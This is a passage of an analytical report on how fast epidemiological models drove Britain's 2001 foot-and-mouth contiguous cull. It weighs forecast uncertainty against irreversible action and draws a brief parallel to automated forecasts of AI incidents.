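# Acting on fast model forecasts when the action cannot be undone: the 2001 foot-and-mouth cull and automated forecasts of AI incidents

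## The 2001 epidemic and the decision to cull

The 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic was one of the largest outbreaks of the disease on record. Officials declared the disease on 2,026 farms in Great Britain, according to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002). The campaign against it killed more than six million animals, most of them on farms where no vet had found the disease. Epidemiologists built computer models within weeks, and ministers received the forecasts before anyone could compare them with events. Relying on those forecasts, the government ordered the killing of apparently healthy livestock on farms next to infected ones. Vets and modellers still disagree about whether that helped. People who receive forecasts from AI systems, including forecasts of accidents involving AI, may also have to choose between acting at once and waiting to see.

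### The disease, and why vets kill infected herds

Foot-and-mouth is a viral disease of cloven-hoofed animals, including cattle, sheep, pigs, goats and deer. Its main symptoms, according to the National Research Council's *Emerging Animal Diseases* (2002), are fever and blisters in the mouth and on the feet, which make animals salivate and go lame. Most adult animals survive, but some stay lame, breed badly or give less milk, and some remain a source of infection.

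Most animals survive foot-and-mouth disease, but whole herds are killed mostly because it can spread before symptoms appear. An animal can shed virus for some days before the first blister and for about a week after. A very small dose is enough to infect another animal, and the virus travels on boots, lorries and fodder as well as in breath, milk and dung. By the time a farmer notices something wrong, the neighbours' animals may have it too, but killing the herd at least stops it producing more virus.

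Trade is the other reason, because countries free of the disease ban meat and livestock from countries that have it. In 2001, European Union law banned routine vaccination and allowed emergency vaccination only as part of a slaughter policy. Britain regained its place on the international list of disease-free countries in January 2002, and the last special restrictions on its meat and animal exports ended two weeks later. *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor, 2006) describes the traditional method as rapid detection and slaughter of infected animals, together with any susceptible animals that may have had direct or indirect contact with them.

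Rapid detection was difficult in 2001 because sheep spread most of the virus. Their symptoms are faint and brief, and only a few animals in a flock show them at any one time. Vets typically diagnosed cattle two days after signs appeared, and sheep at least five days after.

### Infected, exposed, next door

Officials used three categories to decide which farms' animals to cull. An *infected premises* (IP) was a farm where officials had declared foot-and-mouth disease. They could base the declaration on a positive laboratory test or a vet's examination, and in nine cases out of ten they relied on the examination. A *dangerous contact* (DC) was a farm that vets judged, case by case, to have been exposed, for instance because a contaminated vehicle had visited it. A *contiguous premises* (CP) was a farm that shared a boundary with an infected one. Vets needed some account of how the virus might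 have reached a farm to name it a dangerous contact, whereas officials could identify contiguous premises with little more than a map.

Officially, contiguous premises were a type of dangerous contact. The Animal Health Act 1981 allowed ministers to order the slaughter of animals that had the disease, that officials suspected of having it, or that appeared to have been exposed to it, so being next door had to count as exposure. In October 2001 the government published a bill to extend the power to any animals whose slaughter was necessary to prevent spread. The categories were also recorded inconsistently. *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues, 2009) notes that the same sort of farm might be entered in the database as a dangerous contact, as a contiguous premises or simply as "other".

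Killing animals on a farm with no visible disease can slow an epidemic in two ways. If the animals are already infected, slaughter removes them before they shed much virus. If they are not, it leaves one fewer farm that the virus can infect. Only the first was an official aim in 2001, as Tildesley and colleagues point out, but a model of the epidemic includes both effects.

### From February to September 2001

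The outbreak most likely began on a pig farm at Heddon-on-the-Wall in Northumberland, which fed its animals unprocessed swill, or waste food. The virus passed to sheep on neighbouring farms. Sixteen of those sheep went to Hexham market on 13 February, and from there the infection spread undetected through other markets, especially Longtown near Carlisle, while dealers carried it to Devon, Cheshire and south-west Scotland. On 19 February a vet noticed suspicious signs in pigs awaiting slaughter during routine checks at an abattoir in Essex, and the laboratory confirmed the disease the next evening. By then the virus had reached at least 57 farms.

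The government banned all movement of susceptible livestock throughout Great Britain at 5 pm on 23 February. In the three days between confirmation of the disease and the ban, the virus is thought to have reached another 62 farms. The Ministry of Agriculture had thought a national ban was out of proportion to the evidence, and even on the 23rd many in the livestock industry called it premature because vets had confirmed only a handful of cases. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised the government, later estimated that a ban on the 20th might have cut the size of the epidemic by a third to a half, though the model he used was still in development.

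For the next three weeks the government followed the traditional policy of slaughtering animals on infected farms, then tracing and slaughtering dangerous contacts, but the slaughter fell behind the epidemic. On 11 March, with 164 cases confirmed and more than 40,000 carcasses rotting on the ground in Cumbria, the agriculture minister, Nick Brown, said on television that he was "absolutely certain" the disease was under control. The Lessons to be Learned Inquiry's official report, *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001* (2002), judged that the disease was at that stage out of control by any reasonable measure. The day after the interview, the ministry's modellers tentatively reported that there might be 1,000 to 2,000 cases in total.

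Policy then changed several times in a fortnight:

- 13 March: the ministry sent its case data to epidemiologists at Imperial College, Edinburgh and Cambridge.
- 15 March: ministers approved a cull of 700,000 sheep on 2,000 farms within three kilometres of infected ones in north Cumbria and south-west Scotland, where Longtown market had probably scattered the virus. Slaughter began on 22 March.
- 21 March: vets gained permission to slaughter on suspicion, without enough evidence to be sure of the disease.
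- 23 March: the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, David King, proposed the contiguous cull at an emergency meeting chaired by the Prime Minister, and the meeting adopted it.
- 27 March: the cull became official, with a target that the rest of the argument turns on, the 24/48-hour rule. Slaughter was to follow within 24 hours on infected farms and within 48 hours on neighbouring ones.

Slaughter teams rarely met the target, and some contiguous farms kept their animals. Daily confirmed cases peaked at 50 on 30 March, three days after the cull became official. Infections must have peaked earlier, because cases were confirmed some time after infection, but how much earlier is disputed.

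On 26 April the government relaxed the contiguous cull. Cattle on a neighbouring farm could now be spared if they showed no signs of disease and the farm kept good biosecurity (disinfection and control of visitors), and the government also exempted some rare breeds of sheep. The audit office links the change to the number of vets, as there were now enough to patrol farms and watch the animals. Kahn (2009), in *Modeling disease spread*, attributes it to public anger after a calf was found alive under a pile of slaughtered animals in Devon. Both could be true. In Wales vets had been making such local assessments from the outset because the Welsh rural affairs minister insisted on it. The three-kilometre cull ended in mid-May. Smaller outbreaks continued for months, and vets confirmed the last case on 30 September, on a farm near Appleby in Cumbria.

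### What the slaughter amounted to

Officials slaughtered livestock on 2,026 infected premises, on 250 farms suspected of infection, and pre-emptively on 8,570 more. *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic* (Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues, 2008) breaks down most of the pre-emptive figure. The "other" row below is roughly the 2009 total minus the paper's counts.

| Reason for slaughter | Farms |
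|---|---|
| Infected premises | 2,026 |
| Slaughter on suspicion | 250 |
| Dangerous contacts | 1,423 |
| Contiguous premises | 3,619 |
| Three-kilometre sheep cull | 2,980 |
| Local culls, mainly in north-west Wales | 280 |
| Other pre-emptive culls | about 270 |

Fewer than one in five of the farms whose animals were culled to control the disease were infected premises. The farms in the table made up about 6 per cent of the 188,496 livestock farms in the modellers' data.

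The number of animals killed is less certain, and published totals range from about six million to about ten million. The audit office counts 4.2 million killed for disease control on infected, suspected, neighbouring and otherwise exposed farms. It counts another 2.3 million killed under two schemes for healthy animals that their owners could no longer move or sell, for a total of 6.5 million. Lord Whitty, a minister in the department, gave the same total when another peer asked him about a reported figure of ten million, according to Hansard (2002), the official record of parliamentary debates. *Foot and Mouth Disease and Cryptosporidiosis* gives a total of 6,245,349 because its count of welfare slaughter is lower.

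All of these figures leave out many newborn lambs and calves. Valuers priced them together with their mothers, so they never entered the compensation database, and the ministry told the auditors that it could not estimate how many there were. A June 2001 report in *Farmers Weekly*, *Labour accused of cull cover-up* (Wright, 2001), used Scottish data to suggest that the official figures might be missing two million animals. Kitching and colleagues put deaths from the epidemic and its control together at approximately ten million. That total would require some 3.5 million unrecorded deaths on top of the 6.5 million, which is possible, but there is not enough evidence in the surviving records to settle the question. The safest estimate is in *Parallels, differences and lessons*, which gives more than six million animals plus an unknown number of young ones, or roughly 12 per cent of the country's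 farm livestock.

The audit office puts the number of animals killed on contiguous farms at about 1.2 million, and this is the figure to weigh against whatever the contiguous cull achieved. Kahn attributes nearly six million deaths to the contiguous cull, which is misleading.

### Acting before the evidence is in

In this report, a *fast model* is one that its builders fit to the first data from an emergency and use for advice before later data can test it. In 2001, the university teams received the ministry's records on 13 March and delivered preliminary analyses on 16 March. The contiguous cull was adopted on 23 March.

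The value of such advice depends a good deal on the action it recommends. An *irreversible action* is one whose main harm nobody can undo if the forecast proves wrong. Slaughtering a healthy dairy herd is a clear case, because paying the farmer the market price does not bring back the herd. A *holding action* limits harm while people gather evidence, and they can lift it afterwards. The ban on livestock movements was a holding action, imposed at first for only seven days to give vets time to trace sheep. But most of the 2.3 million healthy animals in the welfare schemes died because the ban and the loss of exports had left them stranded, so a holding action that lasts long enough also starts to cause irreversible harm.

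*Confirmation* means evidence, independent of the forecast, that the predicted harm is present or coming. In 2001 the best example was the testing of samples from suspected farms at the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey. A positive first test could give an answer in three or four hours, but after a negative one the laboratory might need up to four days of further work to be sure, twice as long as the 24/48-hour rule allowed for culling a neighbouring farm.

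An *automated forecast* is a probability or quantity that an AI system produces without a human forecaster. For example, a language model might read the week's news and estimate a 15 per cent chance that regulators will suspend a robotaxi service within three months. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, under some definitions, nearly did. In one such incident in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona.

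With both the farms and the AI systems, a forecast arrives before anyone can check it, the harm may be growing in the meantime, and the proposed remedy cannot be undone. Confirmed cases of foot-and-mouth rose from 514 on 23 March 2001 to 829 a week later. Had ministers waited that week for better evidence, about 300 more farms would have been confirmed as infected in the meantime, although many of them had caught the virus before 23 March and would have become cases whatever ministers decided. If the epidemic was still growing, each day of delay would let the virus reach more farms, but if it had already peaked, the cull was killing healthy herds for little benefit.

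The fall in cases after the cull does not show whether the cull was needed, because cases would have fallen either way. Judging the cull requires the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without it, which nobody observed. Tildesley and colleagues (2009) simulated it and concluded that a national policy of culling contiguous premises reduced the number of farms that lost their livestock. Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues, in *Destructive tension* (2011), concluded from the course of the epidemic that traditional slaughter and the movement ban had controlled the spread of infection seven days before the contiguous cull began.

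## How the models worked and became policy

In the second half of March 2001 the government took advice based on three computer models of the epidemic. Imperial College London built one, the universities of Cambridge and Edinburgh built another together, and the ministry's own epidemiologists ran a simulation program called InterSpread. Participants usually speak of four modelling teams, probably because they count Cambridge and Edinburgh separately. Although the models' designs differed considerably, they led to nearly the same advice, which was to kill animals on infected farms faster and to kill those on neighbouring farms as well.

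### The three models

Roy Anderson and Neil Ferguson led the Imperial team. They used the ministry's records of confirmed cases to estimate how readily the virus was spreading between farms as the weeks went by, and used those estimates to set up a model that they could run forward under different policies. The model was deterministic, so the same inputs always gave the same curve. It allowed for the way contacts between farms changed after the movement ban, so the historian Warwick Anderson (2021) goes a little too far in *The model crisis* when he describes it as a uniform population of animals spread over uniform space. But the model held no map of real farms, and the early version did not distinguish dairy farms from sheep farms. These simplifications let the team get answers quickly.

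David King, the Chief Scientific Adviser, presented Imperial's forecast to journalists on 4 April. Under the forecast, new cases could fall below 10 a day by 14 June if slaughter teams met the 24/48-hour rule (FWi, *Disease has peaked, say scientists*, 2001).

The Cambridge and Edinburgh group, which included Matt Keeling and Mark Woolhouse, modelled every livestock farm individually, with its location, area and number of animals. Their model was stochastic, meaning that weighted chance determined which farms caught the disease, and the group ran it many times to see how much the outcomes varied. They set its parameters (the adjustable numbers that govern spread) in two stages, first finding the values that made the observed cases most probable, then adjusting them until the simulated epidemic in each region resembled the real one. On the University of Warwick's *Impact* page, Keeling's group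 describes its fitting in 2001 as "somewhat ad-hoc", because the aim was to produce useful predictions and there was no time to be fussy about statistical method. In its preliminary analysis, the group found that the existing controls were not slowing the spread enough.

Before the epidemic, InterSpread's designers built it to simulate foot-and-mouth spreading between farms in New Zealand, which was free of the disease, so that officials there could plan ahead, according to the review *Challenges to the Application of Spatially Explicit Stochastic Simulation Models*. The ministry ran it daily in 2001. Elliot Morley, a minister in the department that replaced the agriculture ministry, later told MPs that it had been accurate about the epidemic's final size (Hansard, 2002).

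On 12 March the ministry's modellers suggested a total of 1,000 to 2,000 cases, and the final count was 2,026. About ten days later, King said there could be more than 4,000 cases by June. Private Eye's *Not the foot and mouth* (2001) records 1,718 by 31 May. But either forecast is hard to score without knowing what policy it assumed. If the ministry's range assumed the traditional policy, its accuracy is awkward for the cull's defenders. If King's figure assumed the traditional policy, he can say the cull kept it from coming true.

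### One transmission calculation

At the centre of the Cambridge and Edinburgh model is a single multiplication, which the computer repeats for every pair of farms in which one is infectious and the other is not:

rate of spread from A to B = infectiousness of A × susceptibility of B × kernel at the distance between them

The *transmission kernel* is the curve that relates the distance between two farms to the chance of spread between them. The group estimated it from contact tracing, which relied on vets' judgements about which farm had infected which. After the movement ban, the curve was high at short distances and fell steeply, with a long, thin tail for occasional long-distance spread.

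In an example with invented numbers, Farm A is infected and has 100 cattle and 200 sheep. Farm B, one kilometre away, has 50 cattle and 500 sheep.

1. Infectiousness of A. Suppose a cow gives off twice as much infection as a sheep. Then A scores 100 × 2 + 200 × 1 = 400.
2. Susceptibility of B. Suppose a cow is ten times as easy to infect as a sheep. Then B scores 50 × 10 + 500 × 1 = 1,000.
3. Kernel. Suppose its value at one kilometre is 0.0000002. The rate is 400 × 1,000 × 0.0000002 = 0.08 a day.
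4. Chance of infection. If A is infectious for four days, the rate adds up to 0.32, and the chance that B catches the disease is 1 − e^(−0.32), or about 27 per cent.

The four days might be three before anyone notices the disease and one more until slaughter. If slaughter takes two days longer, the chance rises to 38 per cent, which is the argument for the 24-hour half of the rule. At five kilometres, if the kernel is twenty times lower, the chance over four days is only 1.6 per cent. (The group's later versions also raised herd sizes to a power, so that doubling a herd need not double its infectiousness.)

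Suppose every infected farm has four neighbours like B and thirty similar farms five kilometres away. On average it infects 1.1 neighbours and 0.5 distant farms, or 1.6 farms in all, and the epidemic grows because each case produces more than one new case. If slaughter teams kill the animals on all four neighbouring farms before any of them can pass the virus on, each infected farm infects only 0.5 farms on average. The epidemic then shrinks because the teams have removed the farms the virus was most likely to reach.

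The answer can reverse, however, if the virus spreads half as easily from the start, for example because the movement ban and faster slaughter have begun to work. Each epidemic in the table starts with 100 infected farms, and the totals include every farm that loses its animals before the disease dies out.

| | Kernel as above | Kernel halved |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given neighbour is infected | 27% | 15% |
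| New cases per case, infected farms culled only | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| New cases per case, neighbours culled too | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Farms lost, infected farms culled only | grows until farms run out | about 590 |
| Farms lost, neighbours culled too | about 950 | about 660 |

In the first column the cull saves many farms. In the second it increases losses by about 70 farms, because the epidemic would have died out anyway and the cull takes four neighbouring farms for each case. The toy version overstates the cull's benefit by assuming that teams always arrive in time, and overstates its losses by giving every infected farm four neighbours of its own, when real neighbours overlap. Still, the policy question in March 2001 was roughly which column Britain was in, and the modellers had about a week with the data to decide.

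The real model also had to identify each farm's neighbours. Officials did this with maps and local knowledge. The modellers had the location of each farmhouse and the area of each farm, so they drew boundaries around the farmhouses and counted farms as adjacent if their boundaries touched. Many British farms consist of several scattered parcels of land, but Tildesley and colleagues treated each farm as a single block, except for parcels that had their own census number.

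### From projection to order

The modellers met at the Food Standards Agency on 21 March, eight days after the university teams received the ministry's records. They concluded that the epidemic was out of control. In Kahn's account, they expected thousands more cases, thought the peak might not come before early May, and proposed what became the 24/48-hour rule. That evening Roy Anderson told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the infection would not peak "for many weeks to come". Two days later King put the proposal to the Prime Minister's emergency meeting, which adopted it.

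King's scientific advisory body, the FMD Science Group, brought virologists and modellers together. It first met on 26 March, according to *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks* (2016) by Alex Donaldson, who ran the Pirbright laboratory in 2001 and sat on the Group with his colleague Paul Kitching. That was three days after ministers had approved the contiguous cull and one day before the cull became official. The Group met daily for its first three weeks and 31 times by 1 November. Pirbright's scientists objected to the cull, but by then they were asking the government to reverse a decision.

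They also felt outnumbered. Donaldson writes that four teams of modellers dominated the Group and that for long periods he and Kitching were "spectators". He quotes David Shannon, the ministry's chief scientist, as saying that a formally constituted advisory committee would have looked very different. A submission from an organic-farming body, on the website of the Organic Research Centre (2020), says its representatives heard Pirbright's deputy director complain to King that the modellers and King's committee were ignoring the laboratory's information on how the virus spreads. Both sources are hostile to the modellers, and Donaldson was writing fifteen years after he lost the argument. But the evidence for the imbalance in membership does not depend on their recollections.

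Accounts differ on how far the models caused the decision. Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor thought that Imperial's model "probably had the most influence on early policy decisions", particularly the contiguous cull, in a passage that an MP read out in Parliament (Hansard, *Parliamentary Debate*). A modeller interviewed for *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) instead remembered ministers using models to bolster decisions they had already made.

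I think the first account fits the contiguous cull and the second fits some of what happened around it. Ministers approved the three-kilometre sheep cull on 15 March, the day before the university teams delivered anything. Donaldson, who had good reason to blame the modellers for more, says the contiguous cull was the only one of the three new slaughter policies that came from mathematical modelling. Ministers also did not always follow scientific advice. The Science Group unanimously favoured vaccinating 200,000 housed cattle in Cumbria before they went out to spring pasture, and letting them live, but the National Farmers' Union and the food industry resisted, and the government did not vaccinate. A forecast that supported more slaughter under an existing slaughter policy met much less resistance than the advice to vaccinate, which threatened exports.

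The Imperial analysis appeared online in *Science* on 12 April as *The foot-and-mouth epidemic in Great Britain* (2001), nearly three weeks after the meeting that adopted its main recommendation. The team predicted that slaughtering suspected animals faster would slow the epidemic, but that quicker control needed "ring" culling or vaccination around each outbreak. They expected culling to work better than vaccination. The Scientist reported that the best combination was to slaughter sick animals within 24 hours and cull everything within 1.5 kilometres within 48 hours. Even with consistent enforcement, the team expected the disease to affect 16 per cent of British farms.

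A 1.5-kilometre ring and a shared boundary select different farms. In a district of small farms, the ring takes in many holdings that touch nothing infected, while a large hill farm might border an infected one and have its flock several kilometres away. Officials chose the boundary rule, which they could apply with a map. Their reasons were respectable but had little to do with epidemiology. A 2004 review by Haydon, Kao and Kitching, which Christley and colleagues quote at length, gives simple decision-making and ease of management as the main arguments for the rule, along with the political value of a clear policy in a time of chaos.

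### King's 17 per cent

In a Commons statement on 9 April, printed by Just Food, the agriculture minister, Nick Brown, said that all four modelling groups had reached the same two conclusions. He called the 24-hour target the highest priority and said that slaughter teams were meeting it in nearly 80 per cent of cases, and that some areas were achieving about 70 per cent on the 48-hour target. His account of compliance was more favourable than later records support.

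Later in 2001 King defended the modelling before MPs who were examining the government's handling of the epidemic. He said 17 per cent of contiguous farms would become infected, and he insisted that the figure came from this outbreak and not from a general theory of epidemics. "Please do not say it is just a computer model," he told the MPs. He said the models used incubation periods and other values taken from the early cases.

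If the 17 per cent figure was right, about one neighbouring farm in six would have caught the disease. Of the 3,619 farms whose animals were culled as contiguous premises, roughly 600 would have been infected and 3,000 would have stayed healthy, at least for the time being. Counting farms alone, culling six to remove one infected farm was worthwhile only if that farm would have led to the loss of more than five others, directly or through further spread. So the 17 per cent cannot justify the cull unless one also knows whether the epidemic was still growing, which was disputed. What vets and laboratories found on the culled farms is separate evidence.

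Ministers seldom described the risk as one in six. The legal power to cull animals on neighbouring premises rested on exposure, so Brown told the Commons that these premises "will have been exposed to infection". Hansard records that Lord Whitty gave the same answer in July 2002, again using the words "will have been exposed", when a peer asked about a research article by Donaldson. Exposed animals do not always become infected, so the ministers' statements could be true even if the risk was one in six. But a farmer who heard that his cattle had been exposed would not have learned from this that they had a five-in-six chance of staying well.

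King also showed the MPs a graph of three curves, A, B and C, which Imperial had projected for different control policies using data up to 29 March. Later cases had followed curve C, the one for the policy that the government adopted. "The prediction was not too bad," he said. The fit is close, but it is much weaker as a defence of the decision than as evidence of good forecasting. The emergency meeting was on 23 March, six days before the data ended, so it could not have used this projection. The forecasts it did have included a peak that might not come before May. Reported cases peaked on 26 March, according to Haydon, Kao and Kitching, three days before Imperial's data stopped, although the daily count of confirmed cases was highest on the 30th. Curve C also assumed that teams would meet the 24/48-hour rule, which they often missed, so cases followed the curve even though the policy was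 only partly carried out. The argument for the cull also needs curves A and B to be right, and nobody could check them because nobody tried those policies.

### What the virologists objected to

Donaldson and Kitching accepted the half of the rule that required killing quickly on infected farms, which experience in Britain in 1967–68 and in Denmark in 1982 had shown to work. They were "vehemently opposed" to the 48-hour half and objected mostly to Imperial's assumptions about the biology.

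The first assumption was that the virus infects a whole herd or flock at once. In a real herd one animal usually falls ill before the others, so the farm's output of virus starts small. Donaldson adds that in the model the output immediately reached its maximum and stayed there until slaughter, whereas real animals stop shedding. Both assumptions make an infected farm look more dangerous than it is, and Donaldson says they grossly exaggerated the risk of spread.

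This criticism has a partial answer that I have not seen the critics address. The modellers fitted the overall rate of spread to the actual cases, so if they overstated how much virus a farm gives off, the fitting would have lowered some other number to compensate. The total spread would then be about right, but its timing may still be wrong, and the benefit of the 48-hour rule depends on how much of a farm's spread happens early.

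The complaint about species is harder to answer. Animals differ greatly in how much virus they excrete and how much it takes to infect them, and the dose needed also depends on the route. Donaldson gives about 10 infectious units as enough to infect a cow that breathes the virus in, against 100,000 to a million for one that swallows it. A rule that treats a pig farm, a dairy herd and a few sheep on a hill as equally dangerous neighbours will kill many animals that posed little threat. The Cambridge and Edinburgh group did separate cattle from sheep. Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson at Imperial had accepted the point by the autumn, when the cull was over. *Transmission intensity and impact of control policies* (2001) found that the mix of species, the number of animals and the number of separate land parcels on a farm were central to explaining why the disease spread differently in different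 regions.

Kitching and colleagues made the broader case in 2006, calling the 2001 models "unvalidated", meaning that nobody had tested them against an epidemic other than the one they were fitted to. They saw the episode as a warning about "scientific opportunism". Christley and colleagues quote a critical review, almost certainly Kitching's, in which the reviewers noted that the livestock numbers came from an out-of-date census and that nobody knew how this strain of the virus spread or which farms it had reached first. The reviewers concluded that it was inappropriate to use the models for prediction.

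The farm data clearly had flaws. Of the 188,496 livestock farms that Tildesley and colleagues list, only 142,496 were in the June 2000 census, and a June count is a poor guide to flocks in March. Keeling's group acknowledged in the online supplement to its 2001 paper that its data probably greatly overstated the number of sheep in Wales, which might be why the model predicted slightly too many cases there. The group did not think the error changed its conclusions, and suggested that fitting the model would partly compensate for it.

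The modellers' main reply is that they had no choice. One of them, whom Donaldson quotes and disagrees with, wrote that the first Imperial model dated from the opening weeks of the epidemic and was "necessarily a crude approximation". Another told Christley and colleagues that the published knowledge of the virus was largely qualitative. A few specialists had a gut feeling for how the disease behaved, but hardly anyone had put numbers on it. So the modellers wrote down assumptions about incubation and infectiousness and asked experts whether they looked reasonable. Donaldson remembers being a spectator, which suggests that this consultation did not always go well. The modellers' reply seems to me a good defence of building the model but a weaker defence of the cull, because a crude model may be the best available and still be too crude to support killing a million animals. The Royal Society's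 inquiry sided with the critics on this point, finding it unsatisfactory to rely on models developed during an outbreak.

Woolhouse replied in a 2003 paper that several models built in different ways had all found that traditional methods were failing and that culling on neighbouring farms would save livestock overall. Morley made the same point when he called the results "broadly consistent". This agreement is some evidence, but weaker than it sounds, because the teams used the same case records and many of the same assumptions. One modeller told Christley and colleagues that the models might all share the same inaccuracy. Another said that the groups did not work in much isolation and that there was "no rogue group". Haydon, Kao and Kitching add that every team tested a narrow range of policies, so none could have shown that intensive culling was the only option.

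The two sides are a little less separate than their papers suggest. Kitching, the leading critic, acknowledged in the 2004 review he co-wrote that the models showed clearly, and fairly early, that the traditional policy as previously implemented could not prevent a very large epidemic. Donaldson is listed with Woolhouse and Keeling as an author of a short 2001 paper in *Nature*. His objection was to one model and the rule based on it.

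### How the uncertainty was stated, and to whom

Christley and colleagues, a team of vets, epidemiologists and sociologists, wanted to know how modellers handle uncertainty. They interviewed 24 people, including modellers, advisers and officials, and compared what they said with papers, textbooks and inquiry reports. Most of the material turned out to be about the 2001 epidemic.

They found that modellers expressed more doubt in conversation than in print. In *Science*, Keeling's group described the census and farm locations as an unusual opportunity to study spread. A modeller said in an interview that the same sort of database was compiled by people who need a postal address and do not much mind if the coordinates put a farm in the middle of the North Sea. The group listed seven kinds of uncertainty in its model, which is more than many papers do, but it put the list in the online supplement.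 The first item, the relative infectivity and susceptibility of sheep and cattle, combines at least four separate unknowns.

The same scientist could sound more or less certain depending on the audience. One paper fitting a model to the 2001 epidemic claimed that it could "in many cases predict exactly which farms would become infected". A year later, a co-author helped write a report for the government which said that farm-level output was so uncertain that it was of limited use. King told MPs that modelling projected "what the outcome would be" under each policy, without giving a range. A paper written for microbiologists said the same modelling could be used to explore what different policies might do.

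Some modellers were candid about why they were reluctant to stress uncertainty. One said it is hard to persuade a policymaker to base a decision on a model while also explaining that the model is wrong. Another worried that if he presented several possibilities, officials might ignore advice he believed was important. Their reluctance is understandable, but a modeller who holds back doubts for these reasons is deciding for the minister how much doubt the minister can handle.

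The officials who used the models had mostly stopped asking how uncertain they were. One said that he did not spend much time on the uncertainty in the parameters, since some scientists had presumably checked a model by the time it reached him. Another wanted assurances about the data and did not want people "to make assumptions about disease", though no modeller could avoid making them. A third said that uncertainty in the supporting evidence was of less interest if ministers had already made up their minds. Christley and colleagues connect this with the "certainty trough", a pattern that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found among people who worked on missile accuracy. People who use a number, one step removed from producing it, trust it more than the people who produced it and know its weaknesses.

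They also raise a technical problem that few of the participants mentioned. Modellers usually fitted their parameters so that the average simulated epidemic matched the real one, which assumes that the 2001 epidemic was a typical outcome. It was one of the two largest foot-and-mouth epidemics recorded in Britain. If chance made it that large, the fitted parameters make the virus look more contagious than it was, and any estimate of what the cull prevented will also be wrong.

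The interviews are limited evidence because they covered only 24 people, took place years after the epidemic, and cannot establish what King said to the Prime Minister on 23 March. But the public record is consistent with them. In April 2002 the Conservative MP Ann Winterton asked the government what percentage of error it had expected from the computer model it used during the outbreak. Morley replied in writing that the simulation had proved accurate, but gave no percentage.

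## What field and laboratory records later showed

After the epidemic, vets and epidemiologists could check the contiguous cull against evidence that ministers did not have in March 2001: infection dates estimated from blisters on slaughtered animals, laboratory results, and blood tests from surviving flocks. Most of this evidence suggests that the epidemic had stopped growing before the cull began and that few of the culled farms were infected. It is much weaker evidence of how the epidemic would have gone without the cull.

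### Dating an infection

Vets in 2001 could not observe when a farm caught foot-and-mouth, so they estimated the date. They judged when the oldest blisters on the farm had appeared, then subtracted the incubation period, which is the time between infection and the first signs. If a cow had three-day-old blisters on 30 March and the vet allowed five days for incubation, the estimated infection date was about 22 March. The ministry's records give this estimate for each infected premises, alongside the dates of report, confirmation and slaughter.

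These dates are approximate. Defra (2002), the department that replaced the agriculture ministry, admitted "genuine difficulties" in dating events even on the farms where the outbreak began, partly because the animals infected first had sometimes gone by the time vets investigated. Chis Ster and Ferguson (2007), in *Transmission Parameters of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic in Great Britain*, tested how much dating errors mattered. They moved every infection date at random, mostly by two days or less, refitted their model, and repeated this ten times. The estimates hardly changed. The test covers random errors in the vets' dates, but not an incubation allowance that was wrong in the same direction on every farm.

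Reported cases peak later than infections because the virus has to incubate, and then a farmer has to notice something wrong and call a vet. Chis Ster and Ferguson estimated the average delay from infection to report at 8.6 days in April and 8.8 days from May onwards. Reported cases are therefore still rising on the day infections peak, and may keep rising for another week.

### When the epidemic turned

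Mansley, a government vet in Perth, used this delay to date the turning point. His 2004 conference paper, *The Challenge of FMD Control in the 2001 UK FMD Epidemic*, is an early version of the argument he made with Donaldson and others in 2011. He found that confirmed cases rose steeply until 27 March, and he subtracted five days for incubation to conclude that spread was under control by 22 March. He called five days conservative because a longer delay would put the turning point even earlier.

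The "seven days before the cull" in Mansley and colleagues also depends on the start date chosen for the cull. Mansley's 2004 paper gives 26 March, which makes the gap in Cumbria four days, while Donaldson gives 29 March, which makes it seven. The table shows how the gap varies with the choice of peak, delay and starting date. The nine-day delay is rounded up from Chis Ster and Ferguson's figures, which come from slightly later in the epidemic.

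| Peak in confirmed cases | Assumed delay | Peak in infections | Days before a cull starting 26 March | Days before a cull starting 29 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | 5 days | 22 March | 4 | 7 |
| 27 March | 9 days | 18 March | 8 | 11 |
| 30 March | 5 days | 25 March | 1 | 4 |
| 30 March | 9 days | 21 March | 5 | 8 |

Infections peaked before the cull began in every row, although in one by only a day. The regional figures are better evidence because they need no assumption about incubation. Mansley found that confirmed cases in Devon and in Dumfries and Galloway peaked on 22 March, four days before the earliest date for the start of the national cull of neighbouring farms. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, a later study of the daily notifications, also places the start of national culling shortly after the peak.

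So the contiguous cull did not cause the epidemic to peak, and the forecast on 21 March that infection would not peak for many weeks was wrong. But the peak only shows that infections had stopped increasing, and many farms were still being infected afterwards. In Mansley's own account, cases stayed at 40 to 50 a day for about a week after 27 March, then fell more steeply than they had risen, to between 5 and 10 a day from 26 April.

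If a team culled the animals on a healthy farm on 29 March, any infection this prevented the next day would otherwise have appeared in the case figures five to nine days later, between 4 and 8 April. The plateau in cases ended at about 3 April, so the cull probably contributed little to the start of the fall, though it may have contributed to the rest. Other measures were taking effect in the same fortnight, including faster slaughter on infected farms, slaughter on suspicion and the arrival of the army. The national curve does not show how much each measure, including the cull, contributed.

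On 23 March, ministers could not yet have seen the turn in infections. An infection on 22 March would not become a confirmed case until the 27th at the earliest, and the figures ministers had were poor. The Lessons to be Learned Inquiry, in its *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001 Inquiry Report*, found that the systems for collecting information on the epidemic were ineffective for at least three critical weeks in March. Regional centres sent in reports by fax, phone and email, and headquarters had too few staff to type them in. Mansley recommends that a future control centre calculate a daily ratio of current cases to cases in an earlier period for each cluster of farms. A ratio below 1 means spread is under control. The ratio would still lag infections by several days, but officials could calculate it without a model.

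### Places and years without the cull

A better test would compare areas that culled livestock on farms next to infected premises with areas that did not. The closest example is north Cumbria, where, according to Mansley, officials never carried out this contiguous cull. About 700 farms there became infected premises and half the farms kept their stock, yet the epidemic curve was identical to the rest of the country's.

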